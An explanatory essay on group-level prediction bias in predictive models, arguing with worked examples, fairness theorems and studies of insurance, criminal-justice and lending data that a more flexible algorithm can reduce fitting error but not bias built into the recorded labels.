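# Can a More Flexible Algorithm Remove Group Bias That Comes from the Data?

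## What group-level prediction bias is and where it can arise

Predictive models use an organisation's records about a person to estimate something it does not know, such as a student's chance of finishing a degree, a borrower's chance of default, or a patient's medical bills next year. These estimates are never exact, and they become a fairness problem when they are consistently too high or too low for one demographic group. A common remedy is to replace a simple regression with a more flexible machine-learning method, because a model that fits better is expected to be fairer. Whether this works depends on the source of the error.

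In US health insurance, regulators move money towards insurers with sicker members, a practice known as risk adjustment. They set the amounts with a linear regression that predicts each person's annual spending from age, sex and diagnosis codes. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, fitted such a regression to 100,000 privately insured Americans. On average, it underpredicted annual spending by $1,872 for people with a mental health or substance use disorder and overpredicted it by $293 for everyone else. An insurer that loses money on a group has a reason to make its plans unattractive to that group, and Zink and Rose cite evidence that insurers do this through the drugs, services and doctors they cover.

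Someone looking at those figures might well propose a random forest instead. A regression of this kind adds a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so if having both depression and diabetes costs more than the sum of the two, its prediction is too low. A random forest can capture such combinations because it averages many decision trees, each of which sorts people into small cells through a series of yes-or-no questions. Tree methods do fit spending data better. *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* (Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues, 2020) compared linear regression with boosted trees on data from about 1.2 million insured adults. Boosted trees are built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and they explained 38.8% of the variation in spending, compared with 32.7% for linear regression.

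In the original case, however, the formula's diagnosis categories cover only some of the codes for these disorders. Under a fuller coding, 13.8% of the sample had one of the disorders, but only 2.6% did under the formula's categories. So for roughly four in five members of the underpaid group, no input records the disorder, and a forest with the same inputs could infer it only from age, sex and any other conditions that accompany it.

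### Terms and a formula

The target is the quantity someone wants to predict, and the label is the recorded outcome they train the model on. In the insurance case the two are nearly the same, since the regulator wants to know spending and has records of it. In a courtroom they differ more, because the judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show arrests. The data-generating process is everything that produces the records, including the world, the measurements, and who or what gets recorded.

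A model class is the set of functions that a learning method can choose from. Linear regression chooses among weighted sums of its inputs. Flexible models, such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, come from a much larger class that includes curves and interactions (where the effect of one input depends on another). Any of these models can be group-aware, with group membership among its inputs, or group-blind, without it. A group-blind model can still use information about group membership, because other inputs often serve as proxy features, meaning that they carry that information. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out that a patient's sex is identifiable from a chest X-ray, so a model with no field for sex can still apply different rules to men and women.

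Group-level prediction bias is the difference between two groups in average prediction error, where the error is the prediction Ŷ minus the true target Y:

B = (1/n₁) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ) over group 1 − (1/n₂) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ) over group 2

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Zink and Rose call this quantity the mean residual difference, and for their regression it is −1,872 − 293, or −$2,165. The overall average error barely reflects this gap, because the shortfall and the excess, weighted by group size, cancel to within about $6 a person.

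Flexible methods can produce the same pattern. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examined machine-learning estimates of how much individuals benefit from a treatment. One set of estimates was correct on average across everyone, but too low for the larger group and too high for the smaller one. With other estimators, the sign and size of the group errors varied by model.

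The formula measures the direction of errors, not their size. A group whose outcomes are hard to predict can have large errors that average out to zero. The group then has no group-level prediction bias, even though the model predicts its outcomes poorly. Much of the fairness literature instead compares squared errors or error rates between groups, so applying its results to B requires some care.

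### Different predictions can all be correct

A disparity is any difference between groups in predictions or decisions, whether or not the predictions are wrong. In Zink and Rose's sample, people with a mental health or substance use disorder cost $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. A formula with no error would therefore predict $5,640 more for people with a disorder. The actual regression predicted about $9,650 for them and $6,170 for everyone else, a gap of under $3,500. Someone who judged formulas by how similar their predictions were across groups would have preferred this biased formula to a perfect one, which is why Zink and Rose reject equal predictions as a goal here and compare errors.

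(Usage varies, and it causes real confusion between papers. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, call any difference between groups in predictions a bias, and keep "disparity" for differences in health outcomes or quality of care.)

A disparity can still be harmful when the model predicts it correctly. Whether a group should pay more or wait longer in jail because of an accurate prediction is a question about the decision based on that prediction, and measuring prediction error cannot answer it.

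### Calibration and equal error rates

Many fairness disputes concern yes-or-no outcomes, where two other measures are the most common. A score is calibrated by group if, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs equally often in every group. Equal error rates requires that the false positive rate and the false negative rate each match across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are classified as high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are classified as low-risk.

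The best-known case in which the two conflict is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race, and both calculations were correct.

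A made-up example with two groups of 200 people shows how that can happen. The score takes only two values, high (a 70% risk of rearrest) and low (30%).

| Group | Score | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| A | Low | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| B | High | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| B | Low | 150 | 45 | 105 | 30% |

The score is calibrated by group, and since the 70% and 30% are also the true frequencies, the average error is zero in both groups. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in group A (30 out of 100) and 12.5% in group B (15 out of 120), while the false negative rate is higher in group B, at 56% against 30%. The error rates differ because the base rate, the share of each group with the outcome, is 50% in A and 40% in B.

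Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the connection into one equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high-risk people who do have the outcome, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in two groups but the base rate (p) differs, then the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) cannot both be the same. In the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores with any number of values. If a score's stated probabilities are correct within each group, the groups can have the same average score among people with the outcome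 and the same average among people without it only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem holds however the score is computed, including by human judgment. Replacing a regression with a forest therefore avoids this conflict only to the extent that the forest approaches perfect prediction.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution, which keeps the scores calibrated and equalises error rates only in the classifications people derive from them. Chouldechova's equation implies that a high-risk classification must then mean different odds of rearrest in the two groups. A fairness constraint is a rule, added to training or applied to the scores, that forces some statistic to be equal across groups. Any such constraint involves choosing which statistic to equalise.

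Calibration by group can also hold despite group-level prediction bias. Suppose people with a score of 70% are rearrested 60% of the time in both groups. The definition still holds because the rates are equal, but the group with more people at that score receives more of the over-prediction.

### Where the error can enter

Group-level prediction bias has several possible origins, and more than one can be at work in the same model:

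- The model class may be too simple for the data. If medical costs climb steeply late in life, a straight line fitted to cost and age will run too low for the oldest patients.
- The data may hold too few examples of a group. Wang and colleagues cite a melanoma detector whose developers trained it mainly on light skin, and which is likely to do worse on dark skin.
- A variable may be missing or badly measured. An omitted variable is something that affects the target and is absent from the inputs, as hormone levels are from many diagnostic models.
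- The label may differ from the target by more in one group than in another, which is label bias. Police who patrol one district heavily will record more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and medical costs can misstate medical need in a similar way.
- An earlier decision may determine whose outcome anyone ever learns. These are selective labels: a bank finds out about repayment only from the borrowers it approved.

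A more flexible model class directly addresses the first of these origins but can aggravate the second. Petersen and colleagues explain that when groups differ a great deal and the model is very flexible, the majority's examples do little to steady its estimates for the minority, so those estimates vary widely by chance when the minority sample is small. The other origins lie in the data-generating process, and there is a mathematical argument that part of the resulting error does not depend on the choice of model.

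Irvin and colleagues' spending data suggest how leaving out a variable can bias predictions for a group. Their boosted trees, with only demographic and diagnostic inputs, under-predicted spending by $516 a person in areas where many residents lacked insurance. With neighbourhood variables such as poverty and unemployment added, the same method over-predicted spending there by $83. The confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap, so the size of the change is uncertain. Overall fit barely changed, so an analyst who looked only at that would have seen no reason to add the variables.

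The origins of group-level bias are hard to tell apart in practice. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which classifiers did worse on women for some lung conditions. A shortage of female examples does not seem to explain the gap, which persisted when the researchers trained on women alone. Breast tissue partly obscures the chest in these images, which may make the task harder. Omitted variables and label bias are even harder to distinguish. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model can treat male and female applicants differently even when the labels are sound, if it lacks a job-relevant variable that correlates with gender. It concludes that the two problems often look identical from outside.

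### What an audit compares

An auditor rarely has the target. The usual audit compares predictions with recorded labels, and for any one person

prediction − target = (prediction − label) + (label − target)

Group-level prediction bias, the difference between two groups' average prediction errors, has one part that an auditor can compute from the records and another, the label bias, that the auditor cannot. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch half the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. The records then show rearrest rates of 20% and 10%. A model that predicts exactly those rates has a measured bias of zero. Against actual reoffending, its average errors are −20 and −30 percentage points, so it rates the first group 10 points too high relative to the second. Replacing a regression with a forest that fits the arrest records more closely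 would not correct this.

Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures then current, and warns that audits that use rearrest as the outcome may mislead if offenders in different groups face different odds of being caught. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the predictor stayed calibrated against a corrupted label at every level of corruption. Petersen and colleagues state that the problem is undetectable when the test data share the training data's systematic label errors. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding a person's neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest, the label, while worsening its predictions of crime, the target.

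The problem with selective labels is that they leave some people out of the audit entirely. A bank cannot tell from its records whether its model was too pessimistic about the applicants it turned away. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that the evaluation data come from the decision system one hopes to improve. Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only patients whom doctors choose to send for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

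Detecting label bias requires a second measurement that is closer to the target. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used a count of each patient's medical conditions. When read as a prediction of that count, the output of a model trained on costs overestimated women's counts by 0.73 conditions more than men's. A model trained on the count itself showed no such gap, although both models were penalised linear regressions on the same inputs.

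## Which part of a group gap a better-fitting model can remove

The split that an audit makes in one person's error also holds for group averages. With L for the label, every group satisfies

mean(Ŷ − Y) = mean(Ŷ − L) + mean(L − Y)

A group's fitting error is mean(Ŷ − L), and its label error is mean(L − Y). Label bias is the difference in label error between two groups. Group-level prediction bias is the difference in fitting error between the two groups plus label bias.

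Training acts on the fitting error. A learning method searches its model class for the function whose predictions come closest to the labels, and a larger class gives it more functions to choose from. The label error depends on how the records were made and does not contain Ŷ, so it is the same whether an analyst fits a regression, a forest or a neural network.

With unlimited data, one can work out exactly where a flexible model ends up. For numerical outcomes, most methods minimise squared loss, the average squared difference between label and prediction. Let m(x) be the average label among people with inputs x. For any prediction rule f,

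mean (L − f(x))² = mean (L − m(x))² + mean (m(x) − f(x))²

The cross term drops out because, among people with the same inputs, the labels' deviations from m(x) cancel. The mean of (L − m(x))² is the same for every f, and the mean of (m(x) − f(x))² falls to zero when f equals m. So as the data grow, a method whose model class contains m converges on the average label given the inputs. (For yes-or-no outcomes, m(x) is the share of people with inputs x whose record shows a yes.)

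If the inputs also reveal each person's group, the average of m over a group equals the group's average label. The group's fitting error is then zero, and its error against the target equals its label error. A flexible model accurately reproduces bias in the labels that a rigid model may reproduce only roughly.

### A worked example

Suppose the true outcome is always x², where x is the only input. Everyone in group A has x = 1, so their true outcome is 1. Group B is the same size, but half its members have x = 0 and half have x = 2, so their true outcomes are 0 and 4.

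When the records are correct, x averages 1 across everyone and the outcome averages 1.5. The least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, and its slope is the covariance of x and the outcome divided by the variance of x, which is 1/0.5, or 2. The line is therefore 2x − 0.5. It predicts 1.5 for group A, and −0.5 and 3.5 for the two halves of group B. Everyone in A gets a prediction 0.5 too high and everyone in B gets one 0.5 too low, so the group-level prediction bias is 1. A quadratic regression, which adds an x² term, fits the curve exactly and removes both errors, and therefore the group-level bias.

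Now suppose the record keeper enters B's outcomes 1 too low, as −1 and 3, but enters A's correctly. The recorded points (0, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 3) all lie on the line y = 2x − 1, so a linear regression fits every record exactly. Its predictions are correct for A but 1 too low for everyone in B. The gap is the same size as before, but all of it is now label bias.

An audit against these records would find zero error for everyone in both groups. More flexibility doesn't change the predictions. The x² coefficient in the quadratic regression is zero, and a forest or neural network that fits the records gives the same three predictions. An analyst who compared the linear and quadratic models would wrongly conclude that the true relationship is a straight line.

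The table repeats the calculation for recording errors of other sizes. Each gap is A's average error minus B's.

| B's outcomes recorded too low by | Line, gap against records | Line, gap against truth | Quadratic, gap against records | Quadratic, gap against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In this example, the line's gap against the truth stays at 1 because x averages 1 in both groups, so a straight line gives them the same average prediction whatever the labels are. The quadratic's gap always equals the recording error. Switching to the quadratic therefore halves the gap against the truth when that error is 0.5 and doubles it when the error is 2. In the second case, an auditor with only the records would see the line over-predict B relative to A, see the quadratic remove the problem, and recommend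 the quadratic, even though it is the worse model.

When outcomes are badly measured, one model can look better than another because it is good at predicting the measurement errors. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) describe this as a core difficulty in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. Yes-or-no labels can have the same problem. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), if training labels are wrong more often in one direction than the other, every candidate model learns the same shifted boundary between yes and no.

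### Splitting a difference in predictions

Rambachan and colleagues reach a matching decomposition from a different starting point. They consider a firm whose hiring algorithm gives men and women different average predictions, and split that difference into three parts:

difference in predictions = difference in base rates + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

The base rates here are the groups' true average outcomes, measurement error is what this section calls label error, and estimation error is what it calls fitting error. Subtracting the difference in base rates from both sides gives the two-term identity, with group-level prediction bias on the left and the group differences in label error and fitting error on the right.

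In Zink and Rose's insurance data, where the label is nearly the same as the target, almost all of the group-level prediction bias is estimation error. In the worked example with B's outcomes recorded 1 too low, estimation error is zero. B's true average is 1 higher than A's, and the recording error exactly offsets this difference. The two groups therefore receive the same average prediction, so there is no disparity between them, but B is still under-predicted by 1.

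Rambachan and colleagues write that changes to the algorithm can address only measurement and estimation error, while differences in base rates come from society and call for policy that addresses their causes. The changes they have in mind include better training data and a better measure of the outcome, so someone who changes only the model class and keeps the same data and label can affect only estimation error.

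### When minimising error also calibrates a model by group

There is a serious theoretical case that a flexible model can correct its average prediction for a group, because doing so lowers its error. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and a model's predictions for it average 0.1 below its recorded outcomes. Adding 0.1 to each of those predictions would lower the average squared error across the population by 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002. So if the model class includes the corrected version, a model that gets a group's average recorded outcome wrong has not minimised its error.

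This reasoning applies even to linear regression if group membership is one of the inputs, because the regression can make the correction by changing that input's coefficient. On its training data, a least-squares regression with an intercept and a group indicator has an average error of exactly zero in each group. In the worked example with correct records, adding an indicator for A to the straight line gives 2x for B and 2x − 1 for A, which is right for everyone. A forest can therefore improve less on a regression that includes group membership than on one that leaves it out. It can still correct errors that cancel out within a group, and errors for smaller groups that have no indicator, such as older women with diabetes.

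Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned the general idea into a bound. Their benchmark is the best possible prediction from a person's inputs and group together, which is the average label among people who share both. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds the benchmark's. For squared loss and a group that makes up a share p of the population, they proved that

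calibration gap in the group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / p)

The calibration gap is the average distance between a group member's score and the actual outcome rate among group members with that score. Having no gap is stricter than calibration by group as defined earlier, because scores must also match outcome rates, but the bound covers both versions. A group's fitting error cannot be larger than its calibration gap, so the theorem also limits the fitting error. The bound is looser for smaller groups. With an excess loss of 0.0004, it is about 6 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and about 18 for one that makes up a twentieth.

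For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from limited training data and shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from the model class and shrinks as the class gets richer. The third comes from information about group membership that the inputs lack. If two groups of equal size have identical inputs but average labels of 1 and 3, the best group-blind model predicts 2 for everyone, which is 1 too high for one group and 1 too low for the other. Fitting error can therefore remain however flexible the model is when the inputs lack the right information, as they did for most of the underpaid group in the insurance example.

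Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on two data sets, predicting income above $50,000 from census records of 48,842 people and reoffending from records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In the census data, a logistic regression that did not use the group variable was only slightly less well calibrated than one that did, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped at every tenth of the score range. As the training sample grew, the calibration difference by race approached zero, while the difference in error rates stayed well above zero. Restricting the regression by removing inputs or penalising large coefficients increased both its loss and its calibration difference.

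That last result is only indirect evidence that flexibility helps, because removing inputs takes away information as well as flexibility. Liu and colleagues used only logistic regression, so they did not test the effect of replacing it with a forest on the same inputs. They also point out that a model that gives each person their group's average outcome is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot identify who within the group is at risk.

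The bound is of little use for a model that remains far from the best possible prediction, as most models in practice do. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a result that does not need the model to be close. Multicalibration means calibration in many overlapping groups at once. Here the groups are all those that a small neural network, with k nodes, could pick out from the inputs and the prediction. The theorem applies to larger networks of n nodes whose loss is close to the lowest possible at their size. For all but a limited number of sizes n, every such network is approximately multicalibrated for all those groups.

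The proof extends the calculation about raising a group's predictions by 0.1. If a network with n nodes is miscalibrated for some group, attaching the k-node network that identifies the group, plus two nodes to keep the output between 0 and 1, gives a network of n + k + 2 nodes with a lower loss. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so adding that many nodes can reduce it by a large amount at only a limited number of sizes. At any other size n, the best network with n + k + 2 nodes is barely better than the best one with n nodes, so the best one with n nodes cannot be badly miscalibrated.

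The theorem's guarantee is weaker for minorities because it limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the population. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, that product must stay below 0.01 to keep the group's average error within 10 percentage points. If the small networks have 100 nodes, the theorem then allows up to about a million exceptional sizes. Błasiok and colleagues show that a small penalty on network size avoids the exceptions. They also assume unlimited data and near-perfect optimisation, and they warn readers not to conclude that a well-trained network is automatically fair. Their reasons include that the theorem does not protect groups that can't be identified from the inputs, and that it protects smaller groups less.

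They knew of no experiments that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive data. A larger decision tree can incorporate a correction to a smaller one, which is the property the proof relies on, but nobody has proved that the usual methods find the best tree. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that minimising loss once often fails to produce multicalibration in practice, but that a further correction step reliably does.

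In all of these theorems, the outcome is whatever the records contain. The proofs still hold when the records are biased, but the resulting model is calibrated to those biased records. The line 2x − 1 from the worked example has zero excess loss and perfect calibration in both groups, yet it is wrong about everyone in B. The argument for flexibility is sound for fitting error but doesn't apply to label error.

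### Noise, bias and variance in real data

How much of a group difference flexibility can remove in practice depends on where the fitting problem comes from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, developed a way to find out. They compare the size of errors across groups, as measured by error rates or mean squared error, and split each group's figure into three components:

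- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
- Bias, in the statistician's sense, is the distance between that best prediction and the model's typical prediction over many possible training samples.
- Variance is the scatter of predictions from individual training samples around the typical one.

With N, B and V for these components and subscripts for the two groups, the difference between the groups is

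|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

(For error rates, variance counts negatively wherever the model is usually wrong, because scatter sometimes produces the right answer there.)

A more flexible model class reduces statistical bias, tends to increase variance, and does not affect noise. Chen and colleagues describe a difference in statistical bias between groups as typical of linear models applied to curved relationships, where the model fits well only in a small region of the data. If one group lies mostly outside that region, a more flexible class can help that group a good deal.

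Chen and colleagues' measure differs from group-level prediction bias. In the worked example with correct records, the straight line predicts 0.5 too high for everyone in A and 0.5 too low for everyone in B. The mean squared error is 0.25 in both groups, so there is no difference by their measure, although the line systematically favours one group. Chen and colleagues also leave historical bias in the labels outside the scope of their paper. Their noise, bias and variance all describe how well a model predicts the records.

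Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. That predictor has no bias or variance, so its error differs between the groups by the difference in noise, and without new information only added bias or variance can offset this. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 10% for men and 4% for women. Without new inputs, an analyst can equalise the two rates only by making more mistakes about women. Chen and colleagues observe that most fairness methods make this kind of trade-off, and argue that it makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and no one can measure further useful variables.

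In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) later made a similar distinction between discrimination inherent in the data distribution and discrimination due to choices made in developing the model. To find the inherent part, they calculate the best performance any model could achieve under a fairness constraint, given perfect knowledge of the distribution. On standard tabular data sets, they found that the best existing fairness methods were effective at removing the part due to model development. But if the labels are biased, even a model based on perfect knowledge of the recorded data can be wrong about the outcome the labels are meant to record.

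Chen and colleagues applied their method to three data sets. To separate the components of the group gap, they trained models on samples of increasing size, fitted a curve to each group's errors, and extended each curve to estimate the error with unlimited data. Any difference between the groups' estimated errors cannot come from having too little data of the same kind.

The first data set contained census records of 32,561 people, with income above or below $50,000 as the outcome. A random forest trained without gender as an input was wrong more often about men than about women, by 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±6.9 points). It classified 45% of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 39% of high-earning men, but the confidence intervals for these false negative rates overlapped. It classified 11% of low-earning men as high earners, compared with 3% of low-earning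 women.

Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the difference in false negative rates by 40%. The projected differences with unlimited data were still about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. One estimate of the noise put the lowest achievable error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, so a large part of the overall difference would probably remain with any model that uses these inputs. Logistic regression and single decision trees gave similar results to the random forest.

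Chen and colleagues also looked for groups in which the model's errors differed most between men and women. Among executives and managers, it missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. They suggest that the inputs may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories would help more than another model.

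The second experiment used notes on 25,879 adult intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. A penalised logistic regression on the words in the notes had different error rates across five ethnic groups. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, at 10.3% and 10.9%, but very different error rates, so death rates alone do not explain the differences. More training data reduced errors in every group and narrowed some of the gaps. But among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients of the same kind would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more information about each patient, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

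Variance seems to have been the main problem in the third experiment, which predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 for these and 0.224 for books by men. When the researchers extrapolated the errors to an unlimited sample, they were nearly equal for the two groups, which suggests that noise did not cause the difference. When they trained a linear regression on more reviews of women's books and the same number of reviews of men's, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Using more words as inputs reduced the overall error but not the difference between the groups.

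A more flexible model class did not close the gap in any of these three cases. The forest, the single trees and the regressions showed similar patterns in the income and book-review data, and the hospital experiment used only logistic regression. This is weak evidence about flexibility in general, since Chen and colleagues mainly set out to show the value of collecting data. They expect a change of model class to have a large effect where statistical bias is the main source of the difference. Extra flexibility can also increase error when data are scarce. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate model to each group raised the error rates for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

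Their analysis also shows how to measure the effect of model choice on a group difference without knowing the noise. Noise is the same for any two models that use the same inputs and labels, so it cancels when an analyst fits a regression and a forest to the same records and compares their group differences. This is useful because noise is hard to estimate, and in a simulation where the true noise was known, they found that extending the curves did not recover it accurately.

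### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that models can amplify the bias in their training data, and rejects the "surprisingly sticky belief" that they only reflect it. For example, Hooker says the length of training can affect accuracy for groups with few records. So can differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much a model reveals about any one person, usually by adding random noise.

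Both of these choices change the predictions but not the labels or the target, so they affect only the fitting error. Hooker is right about this part of the problem. In the worked example with correct records, the data are perfect and the straight line is the only source of bias. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that a disparity between groups can persist even with abundant, balanced and noise-free data if the model class cannot represent accurate decisions for one part of the population. Changes to the data alone cannot remove that disparity, but a richer model class could.

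In terms of the identity, a model amplifies label bias when the difference in fitting errors has the same sign as the difference in label errors. In the table's second row, the records understate B's outcomes by 0.5 and the straight line adds another 0.5, so the total gap is 1. The quadratic removes the amplification, reducing the gap to 0.5. The remaining gap is the bias in the records, which the quadratic cannot remove.

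Hooker also argues that repairing a data set by resampling or reweighting takes a lot of resources and requires people to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete records of them and their proxies. Changing a model often takes fewer resources, which is a good reason to try it first. But a fall in the measured gap shows only that the predictions have moved closer to the labels. If each group's fitting error is already near zero, as in a regression with a group indicator, a different model can correct almost nothing in the groups' averages, and any remaining group-level bias relative to the target comes from the labels.

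## Missing, noisy and selectively recorded information

If every label is correct, all group-level prediction bias is fitting error, but a flexible model can still leave some of it in place. The inputs may lack relevant information, or the records may omit some of the people whose outcomes the model has to predict.

### Predicting without group membership

Suppose the average outcome is m(X) for people outside a group and m(X) + d for its members, where X is the recorded inputs. A lender might find that members default 10 percentage points more often than other borrowers with the same credit file, so d is 10 points. US fair-lending law bars lenders from using race or gender in their models, so the lender needs a group-blind model.

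With unlimited data, the best group-blind prediction is the average outcome among everyone with the same inputs. If π(X) is the share of members among those people, that average is

m(X) + d × π(X)

This is too low by d × (1 − π(X)) for a member and too high by d × π(X) for a non-member. Averaging the errors within each group and subtracting the non-members' average from the members' gives

B = −d × (1 − R)

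where R is the average of π(X) among members minus its average among non-members. R is 0 if the inputs carry no information about membership and 1 if they reveal it exactly. (It also equals the share of the variance in membership that the inputs explain.)

Suppose two groups are of equal size and d is still 10 points. If R is 0.2, π(X) averages 0.6 among members and 0.4 among non-members. Predictions are then on average 4 points too low for members and 4 points too high for non-members, a gap of 8 points. If R is 0.6, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the errors fall to 2 points, and the gap falls to 4.

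A flexible model can achieve a higher R than a linear regression on the same inputs. Suppose most members of the group are either young homeowners or old tenants. Neither age nor housing identifies them on its own, so a random forest can pick up the pattern but a regression without interactions mostly cannot. Once a model has found every such pattern, R cannot rise without new inputs. If R stops at 0.6, no group-blind model can remove the remaining 4 points with these inputs. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind from group-blind boosted trees, which underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's.

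Proxy features also improve the group average while making predictions worse for people who are unusual for their group. If members need 10 points added to their predictions and non-members need none, someone whose inputs imply a 90% chance of membership gets 9 points. That is 1 too few for a member and 9 too many for a non-member.

New inputs can help by raising R, or by shrinking d if they record whatever makes the groups' outcomes differ. Lung function equations are a real example of the latter. Doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and traditionally of the same race. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for body measurements that could replace race. They fitted equations to data from a large British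 health study and also tested them on a US survey.

With age, sex and height as inputs, adding race reduced the average size of the errors for Black participants by 47% in the British data and 30% in the American data. Once the equation also included sitting height and waist circumference, adding race reduced the errors by 40% and 1%. These two measurements had therefore replaced race almost completely in the American data but only slightly in the British data. Adding immigration status lowered the British figure from 40% to 25%. But it raised the average error for Hispanic Americans from 0.38 to 0.55 litres, so a variable that stands in for missing causes in one population can make predictions less accurate in another.

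### Leaving out a variable

Group membership is one example of an omitted variable. In *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021) studied omitted variables in general and measured group-level prediction bias. They assumed perfectly recorded data and an outcome that depends linearly on two variables, X₁ and X₂, plus random noise that averages zero in each group.

They prove that a regression on both variables has no group-level bias, even if the variables are strongly correlated with membership. If the analyst omits X₂, the coefficient on X₁ absorbs whatever part of X₂ can be predicted from X₁. With β₂ for the true effect of X₂, b for the slope of X₂ on X₁, and Δ for a difference between group averages, the bias is

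B = β₂ × (b × ΔX₁ − ΔX₂)

ΔX₂ is the group difference in the missing variable, and b × ΔX₁ is the part of it that the regression recovers through X₁. The average error across everyone is still zero, so when the groups are the same size, the regression over-predicts one group by as much as it under-predicts the other. Fu and colleagues prove a similar result for probit regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, under narrower assumptions.

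One simulation has two groups of 10,000 people. X₁ averages 1 in both groups, while X₂ averages 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and each variable has a coefficient of 1. Another simulation adds squared terms and an interaction to the true outcome.

| True outcome | Model | Inputs | Size of gap | What the row isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear regression | X₁ and X₂ | 0.002 | Nothing missing, right model class |
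| Linear | Linear regression | X₁ | 2.02 | An omitted variable |
| Linear | Random forest | X₁ and X₂ | 0.001 | Flexibility that the data do not need |
| Linear | Random forest | X₁ | 0.98 | Flexibility with an omitted variable |
| Polynomial | Linear regression | X₁ and X₂ | 0.75 | A model class that is too simple |

Flexibility cannot halve the gap from the omitted variable on new cases, although the forest's 0.98 seems to show that it can. X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so any function of X₁, however complicated, gives both groups the same average prediction. R in the earlier formula is therefore zero, and because the groups' true averages differ by 2, the gap must be about 2.

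Fu and colleagues probably measured the errors on their training data. The average error of their linear regressions is zero to about 14 decimal places, which normally happens only on the data used to fit them. A forest with deep trees partly memorises each training outcome, including the contribution of X₂, so its errors are smaller for people in the training data than they would be for anyone else.

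The gap of 0.75 comes from the model class, so a flexible model should be able to remove it, although Fu and colleagues did not run a forest on these data. The 0.75 also doesn't match the coefficients they print, which imply no gap in this row, so the simulation presumably used other values. A safer illustration of the same effect is the earlier worked example, where a straight line fitted to x² left a gap of 1.

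### Equal noise, unequal errors

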